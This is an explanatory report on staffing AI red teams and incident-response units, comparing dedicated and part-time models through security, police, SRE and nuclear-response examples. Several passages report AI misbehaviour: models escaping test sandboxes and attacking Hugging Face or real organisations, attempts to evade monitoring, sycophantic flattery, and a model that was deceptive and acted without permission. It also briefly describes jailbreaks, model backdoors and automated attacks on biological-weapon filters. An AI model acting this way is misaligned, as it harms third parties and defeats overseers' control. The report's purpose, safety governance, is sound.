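# Full-time and part-time staffing of AI red teams and incident-response units

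## What these units do and how they can be staffed

An AI red team tests an AI system by attacking it or provoking it to fail, so that its developer finds the faults before they do harm. Incident responders detect, assess, contain and investigate harmful events that have already happened, then repair their causes. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, need people for both jobs. They can staff each unit with full-time members, with researchers, engineers or lawyers who take on the work in addition to another post, or with a mix of the two. The choice affects how fast a company can act when a model misbehaves and how well the people responding understand the problem.

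### Two jobs on different clocks

Red teaming usually starts from an idea of what could go wrong. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, staff first model the risk that each dangerous capability poses, then use that risk model to guide attacks and evaluations. Testers try to cause the failure, perhaps by disguising a forbidden request as an innocent one, or by giving the model tools and seeing how far it gets with a task that would be dangerous outside the laboratory. Developers change the model or its safeguards based on the findings, and the testers attack again.

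Work on Anthropic's Mythos model in the first half of 2026 shows the kind of thing testers can find. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's safety grades for AI companies, the model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run. A company that learns this before release can still restrict who gets the model.

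A small incident at OpenAI in 2025 shows what incident response involves. After updating its GPT-4o model, the company found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it rolled the model back to an earlier version. The rollback was an act of containment, which means any action that stops an incident from spreading, such as ending a run or cutting network access. Before anyone can contain an incident, someone usually has to escalate it by passing the warning to people with the knowledge or authority to act.

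The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident response as a real-time operation led by the developer's own technical, legal and security teams, with outside consultants or government agencies joining in serious cases. The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority; a company can be well prepared to report an incident but have no one able to stop the damage.

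For staffing, the main difference between red teaming and incident response is timing. Releases have dates, so a manager can book red teamers weeks ahead. OpenAI, for example, runs a suite of evaluations before it deploys a model and weighs other evidence, including red teaming by human experts, when it judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Some red-team work isn't tied to a release. In a filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer mentions periodic assessments and assessments that follow changes in infrastructure, code or the threats a company faces. Most of that work can still be scheduled. Incidents happen without warning, and the response unit learns of them from an automated alert, a worried employee, a user's complaint or a call from a journalist.

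Responders also handle problems that the testers missed. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early proposal for incident response at AI developers, addresses catastrophic risks that pre-deployment checks miss or that emerge after deployment. It covers only models that users access through an interface the developer controls. Once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, the developer can do little to shut it off, however its response unit is staffed.

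Sometimes a test itself causes the incident. In 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that much open-source AI work depends on. The breakout ran for months before anyone caught it, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident as one reason for the company's urgent work on monitoring and containment. In a case like this the responders need the people who designed the test, even if incident response is formally another team's job.

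### The vocabulary of staffing

A dedicated unit is a team whose members do red teaming or incident response full-time. A collateral duty is specialised work that an employee does part-time, alongside a different main job. For example, an engineer who mostly trains models but handles safety incidents a few days a month has a collateral duty.

Cost is the obvious reason to hesitate over a dedicated unit, and the useful measure here is utilisation, the share of a unit's paid hours that its workload fills. If five people work a total of 200 hours a week and incidents take up 50, utilisation is 25 per cent. The other 150 hours may go into drills, better tools and preventive work, or they may be wasted, and a manager cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

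An on-call rotation is a roster under which employees take turns being reachable and answering alerts. Dedicated staff take turns on call too, so a rotation is not a sign of part-time staffing. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes more than four employees, even if no one falls ill or goes on holiday. An on-call rotation needs fewer because the person on duty can sleep until the phone rings, but the response is delayed while that person wakes up, logs in and works out what is going on.

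A surge is a short period in which an incident creates far more work than the unit normally handles. Gaurav Mitra describes one at Meta in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026). In December 2024 a configuration change caused routing errors in every region of the company's network, and rolling it back did not restore a clean state. Staff halted the training of machine-learning models, stopped deployments and disabled the systems that normally repair themselves. Full recovery took a large effort by many teams, including people cutting and restoring power in data centres, and several days of follow-up. No on-call engineer could have handled it alone. This was an infrastructure failure that no AI model caused, but a serious AI incident could easily require a similar effort.

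Reporting requirements can prolong the work further. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

A company can plan for surges with a core-and-reserve arrangement, in which a small dedicated unit handles the normal load and part-time members back it up when the load jumps. The company selects and trains these part-time members in advance, so colleagues whom a manager pulls in on the day don't count as a reserve.

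### Models from computer security

Computer-security teams faced the same choice long before AI companies did. Jisc, which runs the Janet network for British universities and colleges, sets out four models in *Staffing models for incident responses*.

The first is a core team of full-time staff, which is common in teams with national or international coverage and also found in some universities. These staff should quickly become experts. Jisc advises against keeping them on response work all the time, because it is stressful, often distressing, and leaves few chances to keep up technical skills, so they also need some preventive work.

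In a rota, members divide their time between incident response and another job, such as running computer systems for a different department, and at least one member is always available. Jisc recommends this where one person can cope with the rate of incidents. Rota members tend to know the systems under attack, since they run them in their other job. The organisation also does not depend on one expert. If three or four people share one person's worth of response work, they can cover each other's holidays and resignations. The drawbacks are managerial. Home departments must release their staff when the rota requires it, even during a crisis of their own, and somebody has to settle those competing claims beforehand. Every handover also needs a written record of what responders have done and what they are waiting for, so that the next person does not have to start from nothing.

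Jisc's hierarchy divides the work by difficulty. Incident responders take calls and deal with routine cases, incident handlers manage the smaller number of long or complex ones, and technical experts advise on the few that are new. A large team may permanently assign different people to each role. In a smaller team, the same person may answer calls one week and serve as an expert the next. The fourth model is a hybrid, and in practice most teams are hybrids of some kind.

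Out-of-hours cover is an issue for all four models. Jisc considers a rota the easiest to extend into the night when callouts are few, because more people share the burden. It adds that night staff need the authority to disconnect a machine, and sometimes the whole organisation, without waiting for a manager who can only be reached in office hours.

All this is practitioners' advice, not backed by measurements of how the staffing arrangements performed. It also comes from a setting where familiar incidents occur fairly steadily, and the claim that full-time responders soon become experts depends on that. A frontier AI company may see few serious model incidents in a year, so its full-time responders would have to get much of their practice from drills.

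An older classification comes from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Its *Resources for Creating a CSIRT* (computer security incident response team) lists a 2003 handbook by Georgia Killcrece and three colleagues on the advantages and disadvantages of several organisational models. *CSIRTs*, a guide from the software vendor Splunk, names the five models: security team, internal distributed, internal centralised, internal combined, and coordinating. In the security-team model, administrators handle incidents as part of their ordinary work, with no formal response unit. A distributed team draws its members from across the organisation, a centralised team brings them together, and a combined team does some of each. A coordinating team helps other organisations' teams work together. The handbook is now mainly of historical interest, but its combined model is a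 clear precursor of core and reserve.

### What AI companies have disclosed

The best public source on AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, published in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Its checklist of emergency measures for companies includes a single item that covers a written response plan, a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

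OpenAI answered in its own words each time. It described response leads and on-call rotations "across functions", with close coordination between research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. This description could equally fit a rota like Jisc's or a full-time safety unit that can call a lawyer at night, so it is unclear which OpenAI has.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, ticked the item with the commander and the roster in all three editions. In July 2025 it left only one listed measure blank, a live emergency drill, and it had ticked that too by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. The company first called its staffing figures confidential, then reported 20 to 30 technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and in 2026 reported "10+" in a unit called the Safety Center. These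 counts may cover different teams, so they do not show that the safety staff shrank.

The other companies disclosed less:

- Anthropic referred the Institute to its published policies. One of them, its Frontier Compliance Framework, covers how the company responds to safety incidents, as Anthropic explained when it released the document in December 2025. The company also named a "frontier red team" among its safety research teams, without saying how many people work on it.
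- Google DeepMind and Meta both returned the 2026 questionnaire, but the Institute prints no answer from either on emergency response. Meta did name a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and a separate AI security team.
- xAI reported three AI safety engineers and one product-safety employee in July 2025. It said it could roll back a model and restrict its abilities quickly, and did not tick the item with the commander and the roster. Four people could barely keep one desk occupied around the clock. xAI did not return the 2026 questionnaire.

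These are the companies' own accounts, and the questionnaire does not record part-time duties. Companies count each technical employee once, under that person's primary team, so an engineer with a collateral duty in incident response would be counted only under engineering.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) gives more detail on procedure. The company has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Staff use the AI safety plan to decide whether a possible incident qualifies, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. "Response teams" then investigate its cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary. Longer-term repairs follow, sometimes with a retrospective review, and staff check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. OpenAI does not say whether these teams work on incidents full-time. It claims round-the-clock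 incident response in the chapter on information security, but that cover may not extend to a model that misbehaves without a break-in.

Public information about how these units are staffed is uncertain, as a dispute over another OpenAI team shows. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and had given biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety. It is not disputed that those senior staff were given the work. Whether they still count as a dedicated team depends on how they divide their time, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

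The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a recommendation for the industry. It says that incident response benefits substantially from preparation and from "designated internal teams", and it advises organisations to build on the people and procedures they already have for non-AI incidents. A designated team does not have to be full-time, since a company can name its responders in advance while all of them keep other jobs.

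No study appears to compare staffing models across AI companies. The Institute grades companies on 37 indicators, none of which measures how red teams or incident-response units are staffed. Any comparison therefore has to draw on fields that have employed both full-time and part-time staff for longer.

### Four outcomes to compare

One staffing arrangement can be better than another in at least four ways, and an arrangement that does well on one may do badly on another. Readiness is how soon, and how well, a unit can begin useful work when it is called. It depends on who is awake and whether they have the right accounts, tools and permissions. Training is the instruction and practice, including drills, that members have had. It is the easiest of the four to count, but by itself it is weak evidence that a unit is better. Depth of expertise is how hard a problem the members can solve without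 outside help. Quality of response is how much harm occurred before containment, whether the investigators found the real cause, and whether the repair held.

An incident-response unit needs both readiness and depth of expertise. An on-call engineer may answer within five minutes but be unable to interpret a model's logs, while a specialist who could interpret them quickly may be on a flight. A company ultimately wants high-quality responses, but quality is harder to measure than readiness or depth because serious incidents are rare and varied. Readiness matters less for a red team, since most of its work is scheduled. A red team's quality depends on how many of the serious faults it finds before release, and nobody can count the ones it missed until a user or an attacker runs into them.

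## The case for dedicated full-time units

American police officers have long disagreed about whether their SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams should be full-time, and the case for dedicated AI units is similar to the case for full-time SWAT teams. In *Full-Time vs. Part-Time SWAT* (2007), O'Brien, a retired SWAT sergeant, points out that full-time officers do tactical work every day, while part-timers do it only in training and on callouts. Full-time officers can sharpen their own skills and learn to time their moves with one another. They also go out on more real operations.

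Full-time staff also have fewer people competing for their hours. A part-time officer has a regular supervisor as well as a SWAT commander, and O'Brien mentions supervisors so hostile to SWAT that they refuse to call the team out when they should. Fisher argues in *The SWAT dilemma* that officers without other duties can stay constantly ready. An AI researcher who red-teams part-time faces the same conflict when a product manager wants them to spend a red-teaming week on a launch.

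Full-time members can also use the time between assignments to build tools and run exercises, and they remember past cases when a new one looks similar. Both advantages are easier to see in AI companies.

O'Brien and Fisher, a police lieutenant in California, are giving professional opinions. Neither offers figures on how the two kinds of team perform.

### Three dedicated AI red teams

Google announced its AI red team in 2023. Daniel Fabian, who ran both this team and the company's ordinary security red team, explained why the two were separate in an interview, Help Net Security's *Google’s AI Red Team* (2023). Attacking a machine-learning system takes detailed knowledge of machine learning, which the security team had not focused on. Few people can both break into a network and poison a model, so Google pairs specialists. In a fictional example Fabian gave, the security team gets into internal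 systems by compromising an employee, and the AI team uses that access to plant a backdoor in a model.

Fabian also said that testers in an ordinary exercise can usually try to exploit a possible weakness as soon as they spot it, but with machine learning they often first need to research how a theoretical attack could work in practice. Someone with two days a month for red teaming would struggle to finish that research.

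In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) report that the team's testers begin an exercise by defining an attacker with particular abilities and goals, then work out how that attacker would proceed. They give no headcount. Their account slightly weakens the argument from expertise, since they consider an attacker's mindset the most important asset, and most red teams already have it. They add that many attacks on AI don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics.

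*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) dates Microsoft's AI red team to 2018, when it grew out of the company's existing red-team work. At first the team looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. Its remit now includes harmful content and dangerous knowledge, and its staff have changed accordingly. According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), the team has a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, who would have had no obvious place in a traditional security unit.

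A Microsoft feature on the company's AI red team describes it as separate from both the people who build the products and the ordinary red team. It only finds risks, which product teams must then fix. Between 2021 and October 2024 it carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, 1.5 times as many as the year before. The 2025 paper has 26 authors, which suggests the rough scale of the effort, though some may work elsewhere in the company.

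The split from ordinary security may not last. Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, told CSO Online that AI agents are drawing the two kinds of red team together, because an agent combines the risks of conventional software with those of a model. If they merged, the members could still be full-time, but there would no longer be an argument that AI testing needs its own unit.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is meant to protect society from the company's own models, whereas a security red team protects a company from outside attackers. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, reported that the team had about 15 researchers in September 2025, up from the 11 Schechner had reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024. In March 2026 Anthropic made the team part of the new Anthropic Institute. The Decoder reported that the institute had around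 30 people from three research groups, but it is unclear how many of them were on the red team.

The team runs thousands of tests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and its findings affect releases. Goldman reports that the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. In February 2025, five members were at a conference when a trial suggested that a forthcoming model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya, a news site retelling a TIME investigation, says they ran back to a hotel room and went through the results for hours. Because this was their main job, they could drop everything without asking another manager, but they still could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held the release for 10 days.

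### Tools and memory

Microsoft's PyRIT, an open-source program that automates parts of an attack, is the best example of a tool that came out of a dedicated team. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that the number of products and the range of possible harms had made fully manual testing impractical. Testers now use PyRIT heavily, and it helps them find serious weaknesses faster and cover more kinds of risk.

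Fabian recommends a more gradual approach in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* (2026). Testers automate one piece of a manual exercise, such as scouting a network, and keep the result as a module. They add another in the next exercise and eventually connect the modules. After a handful of operations, the team has an AI agent that can simulate a whole attack. This only works if somebody maintains the modules between exercises. Anthropic asks for similar work in a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. Recruits would build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities, and run simulations in which AI defenders compete against AI attackers.

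Automated red-teaming tools can be very effective. In October 2026 Anthropic reported testing one against its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults. The target was the set of filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the tool beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic does not say which team built the tool, and the comparison is between a machine and outside testers, so the result is not direct evidence about full-time and part-time staff. It does suggest that time spent building tools can be very worthwhile, though part-timers may be able to run a tool like this once it exists.

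Tools also go out of date. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's team, told CSO Online that the team's existing tool broke when GPT-4 arrived, and that attacks used on earlier systems no longer worked. The team had to rebuild its tools and rethink its methods. Some of its years of experience suddenly became less useful, but because the team was full-time, it had the hours to adapt.

One argument for full-time units is that their members see many cases and remember them. Microsoft's testers work on product features, complete systems and frontier models. Tori Westerhoff, a researcher on the team, calls this variety part of its "magic" in Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the Phi-3 series of models, they found that the larger ones generally followed instructions better, a comparison that a tester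 borrowed for a single model could not have made. They warn that this useful trait may also make a model easier to jailbreak, or persuade to ignore its safety training.

A company can also preserve what its testers learn in written records. Google's testers log everything they do during an exercise so that defenders can tell the exercise from a real attack and later check what they missed. The testers then write up the results for other teams as "attack narratives", which anyone can still read after the testers have left.

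Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that records may matter more than memory. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its old test transcripts, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later explained that this quick scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed some, and that a further search in August found a fourth case, from January. Although Anthropic had a dedicated red team throughout, it found these incidents only by searching the transcripts.

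Google's and Microsoft's accounts of their red teams show that full-time teams build tools and spot patterns across products. Neither company has compared its team with part-time testers doing the same work, so the accounts don't rule out that a well-run part-time group could also do these things.

### The price of constant cover

Constant cover, which matters mainly for incident response, is expensive. Filling one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people (168 hours a week ÷ 40), even if nobody is ever away. If each person has five weeks of leave and public holidays, one week of illness and two weeks of training a year, they are available for 44 weeks, or 1,760 hours. Filling the post for 52 weeks takes 8,736 hours, or about five people (8,736 ÷ 1,760 = 4.96). If the company also wants a second person on shift, perhaps one who understands the model while the other handles the infrastructure,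 it needs ten.

Anthropic's advertisement gives a salary range of $320,000 to $850,000, so five people would cost between $1.6 million and $4.25 million a year in salary, though responders may earn less than red-team researchers. Anthropic's revenue was already running at more than $5 billion a year in September 2025, according to Goldman, so even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of it. Finding the people is harder than paying them. Five researchers would have been a third of the Frontier Red Team at the time, and on most nights the one on shift would have had little to do.

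Shift work also reduces one of the main benefits of a full-time team, the shared practice that O'Brien values, because five people who cover one post in turn rarely work together. O'Brien counts only the New York Police Department's emergency unit and a handful of other full-time police teams with round-the-clock cover. Most full-time police teams are on duty at peak hours and on call for the rest of the day. An AI company could do the same, but it may not have peak hours, because training runs and AI agents continue through the night.

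Constant cover is easier to justify where reports arrive steadily. Microsoft's Security Response Center processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, about 30 a day, which is plenty of work for full-time staff even if many have nothing to do with AI. A smaller developer with two or three serious model incidents a year would be paying staff mostly to be on standby.

### Complaints about full-time teams

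Understaffing is the police complaint that applies most directly to AI red teams and incident-response units. O'Brien calls it a primary disadvantage of full-time SWAT, because departments are short of officers and often see the team as a luxury. Only the largest departments can support one. In a 2013 survey that Fisher cites, 4.3 per cent of agencies had full-time SWAT operators.

Fisher proposes that neighbouring departments pool their officers in a regional team. He cites the North County team in Orange County, California, which has more than 80 members from six agencies. But that team is part-time, so it is much better evidence for pooling than for full-time staffing. AI companies would also find pooling harder, because they compete with one another and guard their models closely.

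Companies can bring in outside help for red teaming. Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms with general expertise, and with eight more firms and government institutes on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It acknowledges in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team can fully replicate the knowledge some tests require. Even large standing teams can be too small. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic had redirected about 150 product engineers to security work by the end of August 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a further move of more than 100 employees to safety projects.

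Another common complaint is that full-time teams cause resentment. Patrol officers tend to see full-time SWAT officers as an elite, and O'Brien accepts that there is a real gap between "them" and "us." He wants full-time teams to close it by training everyone else, for instance to respond quickly to a gunman. The same friction could do serious damage at a company like Microsoft, where the red team depends on product teams to fix the flaws it finds. Google's practice of sharing attack narratives probably helps reduce such friction. Fabian said in 2023 that engaging accounts of attacks win attention and investment for machine-learning safety.

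Full-time officers also look available, so commanders give them other work. O'Brien recalls an agency that nearly put its SWAT team on permanent guard duty at a police station. In *Keep Summer SWAT Deployments Balanced* (2009), he warns that departments start to use a successful team for everything, until its members are tired or treat dangerous missions as routine. Some planners scatter team members across a district under patrol supervisors, which destroys the teamwork that justified a full-time unit.

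His remedy is for SWAT supervisors to help plan every operation that involves their team and to control tactics until it ends. That is sensible, but it requires a supervisor with enough standing to refuse a request from above. It also shows that the claim about competing managers is too strong, because senior managers can still take up the whole team's time even when its full-time members have no second boss.

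Misuse is harder to define at an AI company. Anthropic's red team has an explicit duty to publicise its findings. It sits in the company's policy organisation and gives demonstrations to policymakers. It has also published an experiment in which Claude ran a vending-machine business. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that where a red team sits in an organisation shapes its incentives, and that Anthropic's choice probably gives it leverage in Washington. Jack Clark, the co-founder who chose that placement, replied that the team produces evidence for public debate as well as for company decisions. In his view the demonstrations are part of the job, but they take hours that the team's 15 or so members could have spent on testing.

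## The case for part-time responders drawn from other teams

Part-time responders do other work between incidents, so a developer that sees a few serious incidents a year can keep several people ready without paying any of them to wait. Similarly, O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an extract from Google's book on site reliability engineering (Google's name for the job of keeping its services running), says that keeping engineers on call wastes their time if they consistently get fewer than one event per shift.

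It has become harder to argue that incidents are rare at the largest AI developers. By October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents from tests and real use, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. They included attempts to evade monitoring and to escape sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test models. Most were probably minor, but sorting through them is steady work for full-time staff. Part-time responders make more sense at smaller companies, or for the few incidents that need unusual expertise.

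David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy. Redundancy means having more capacity than a normal day requires, so low utilisation is a weak objection to a full-time unit.

A better argument for part-timers is that the people who build a system know its current state. At an AI company, the training code, the tools a model can use and its network permissions may all change within a week. A full-time responder has to look up these changes or ask about them, while the engineer who made them already knows. Google relies on this knowledge even though it has specialist responders. Google's *Being On-Call* explains that a service's developers usually run their own round-the-clock rotation, so a specialist responder who gets stuck can always escalate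 to them.

Part-time duty also spreads people who can recognise an incident across a company. Jisc expects departments that lend staff to a rota to gain skills and awareness. At OpenAI, the breakout that reached Hugging Face went unnoticed for months. A trained responder on the team running the evaluations might have caught it sooner, but that is only a guess, since people can have access to logs for a long time without reading them.

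Finally, part-timers keep practising their main speciality. A biologist who leaves the laboratory to test models full-time will slowly lose touch with current methods, and the red team includes a biologist because it needs someone who knows those methods. Jisc has also found that informed experts outside a response team's daily work often make unexpected and valuable suggestions.

### Google's on-call rules

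Google's reliability engineers spend only part of their time on incident response, and Google has detailed rules to protect the rest. They are not strictly part-timers, because reliability is their whole job, but an AI company that wanted researchers to share on-call work would need similar rules.

Engineers must spend at least half their time on engineering projects, which improve the service and automate repetitive work. They can spend at most a quarter of their time on call, which leaves up to another quarter for other operational tasks.

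Google assumes that two people, a primary and a secondary, are always on call, in week-long shifts. On some teams, the secondary picks up any alerts the primary misses. If nobody is to be on call for more than one week in four, the team needs at least eight engineers (2 × 4).

A team split between two sites needs at least six engineers at each, partly so that neither group is too small to function well. Each engineer is then on call one week in three, or a sixth of all hours if the sites divide the day between them. Google prefers two sites when there is enough work to justify them, because night shifts damage people's health and engineers in a smaller rotation take their turn often enough to stay familiar with the system. However, using two sites requires more coordination.

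Google also allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an average incident takes six hours. That time includes finding the root cause, repairing the damage, fixing bugs and writing a postmortem, a report on what happened and why. With more than two incidents, engineers have no time to investigate properly. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter from a companion book, describes a hypothetical team that regularly gets five incidents per shift. Its members stop the immediate damage but rarely follow up well, and some leave for quieter teams. In extreme cases, a real team can "give back the pager", and the developers then handle all alerts until the system improves.

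An AI company could use the same method to set its own limit, by measuring how long its incidents take and dividing the length of a shift by that time. It shouldn't copy the limit of two, because investigating a model's behaviour may take far longer than six hours.

Engineers can also be on call too rarely, which leaves them overconfident or underconfident and unaware of gaps in their knowledge until something breaks. Google therefore wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter. A rota with two places a week has 26 turns in a 13-week quarter, so it can have at most 26 members. Although a company can teach hundreds of employees to recognise an incident, it can keep only about two dozen in practice at handling one.

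Even those members may go through many shifts without a serious incident. To keep engineers in practice, Google runs "Wheel of Misfortune" sessions, in which they role-play recent incidents, and an annual disaster exercise that lasts several days.

New members also need a lot of preparation before they go on call. Most of Google's reliability teams expect new hires to need three to nine months. One new team of seven in California studied about two dozen topics, such as rolling back a bad release and blocking unwanted traffic. After two months, three of its members began shadowing the outgoing team's shifts. They took over at three months, with the old team as backup, and the four new hires joined the rotation later. An AI researcher who already knows the system might learn faster but would still need more than an afternoon's briefing.

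Google's experience also suggests a weakness in relying entirely on part-timers. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, a reliability engineer, says his colleagues both take shifts and think about how to improve on-call work. Many developers who are on call for their own services have no time set aside to think about improvements.

The limits on time and incidents come from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*. Google now offers a completely rewritten edition, so its current rules may differ. Google gives reasons for the limits but cites no trial comparing them with others, and it developed them for software services that produce alerts far more often than an AI company has serious model incidents.

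### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

The United States relies heavily on part-time responders for nuclear emergencies, which are rarer than software failures and much more dangerous. The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), founded in 1974, responds to nuclear weapon accidents and radiological threats. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, and covers more than 20 programmes. One tracks the winds that could carry radioactive material, and another supports medical staff who treat radiation injuries.

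Many of the team's experts are volunteers or "dual-hatted employees", according to NNSA (2024). For example, a physical scientist at the agency's Los Alamos office may also be on call for accidents involving radioactive material. WGCU News (2024) compared the team to a volunteer fire department whose members have high-level security clearances. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has on-call staff who could travel anywhere in the world after a contamination incident (PNNL, 2025).

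The U.S. Department of Energy's current order on NEST, *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (approved August 2026), requires every laboratory, plant or site that supports the team to identify and train responders and maintain their equipment as part of its normal operations. NEST's parent office provides a standard training programme and tests members' proficiency. Members must earn and maintain a qualification.

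The order frees responders from their main jobs in two ways. First, employees must support training, drills, exercises and operations, including unplanned ones, so a laboratory manager cannot reasonably treat a callout as optional. Second, during a declared exercise or operation, the NEST Director or a delegate becomes the line manager responsible for responders' safety until they are formally sent back to their home stations. Responders therefore don't have to take safety instructions from two managers during an emergency. NEST members are also exempt, as far as possible, from government shutdowns and other work stoppages.

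Planned events can give part-time responders some of the practice that emergencies are too rare to provide. NEST staff spent the summer of 2026 monitoring major public events from the air and among the crowds, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). An AI company could similarly assign its part-time responders to monitor a major release or the start of a large training run.

These rules establish what laboratories must do for NEST, but they don't show how well its members perform. The order requires managers to keep objective performance data and to track lessons from exercises and operations, and those records would be much better evidence of this than the rules.

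Some of NEST's approach should carry over to AI companies. Serious emergencies are rare in both settings, and the necessary expertise is scarce and mostly found in people with other jobs. An AI company could find it easier to release staff from their usual work, because its chief executive has authority over both teams' managers, while the Department of Energy has to write NEST duties into contracts with outside laboratory operators. But AI models change faster than nuclear physics, so responders would need to requalify more often. NEST also has a permanent office that sets standards and organises training, and the volunteers would be much less useful without it.

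### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI may have moved some of its risk work in this direction in 2026, though the company disputes it. OpenAI (2023) had a dedicated Preparedness team when it published its framework for tracking, evaluating and reducing catastrophic risks. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

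According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the Financial Times dated the disputed break-up of Preparedness to the end of that month. In the denial printed in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI said that cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement have their own research leaders. It also identified Saachi Jain as the new head of safety.

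If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI replaced a central team with specialists inside other teams. This would be collateral duty only if those people also had other work, such as improving a model's coding ability. Specialists who only assessed risk would still be full-time. OpenAI's account suggests a dedicated team organised by subject under one leader, though a "research leader" may also lead ordinary research.

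TNW sets out a case for a central team and a case for placing specialists with the engineers. Nobody may act on warnings sent to a central team, while specialists who work with the engineers can raise a problem as the engineers build the model. But after the specialists moved out of the central team, no single team had the whole picture, and outsiders could not tell who was responsible for declaring that a model had become too dangerous. This division of knowledge and responsibility seems the more serious concern for incident response, because a model that breaks out of a test may raise cyber and self-improvement risks at once.

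Later events have not settled how the staff divide their time. On 18 August, the day it sent TNW its denial, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Jain's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI could still act on a warning after the reorganisation, but it doesn't show whether the people who gave the warning were full-time.

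OpenAI's plans for training runs are more informative about staffing. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines on the evidence developers should assemble before they continue a frontier run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the senior managers in charge of a run should be accountable for any incident response, and this should count in their performance reviews. The guidelines, which OpenAI has started to put into practice, give the leaders who build a model a formal duty when it misbehaves, regardless of what has happened to Preparedness.

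### When the main job wins

The main objection to part-time duty is that people usually put their main job first when the two conflict. A researcher's manager notices when an experiment is late, but not when the researcher skips a drill to finish it on time. The conflict is likely to be worst around a launch, when a new model brings new failures and the engineers who understand it best are also needed to launch it.

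A written release agreement can settle the question beforehand. Jisc recommends negotiating in detail with any department that lends staff, so that everyone knows what each person has to do, and warns that the stress of operational work easily damages these relationships. The NEST order is a strong example because it puts responders under a different manager during an operation. At an AI company, the agreement should at least name the person who can call a researcher away and the person who will take over the researcher's work.

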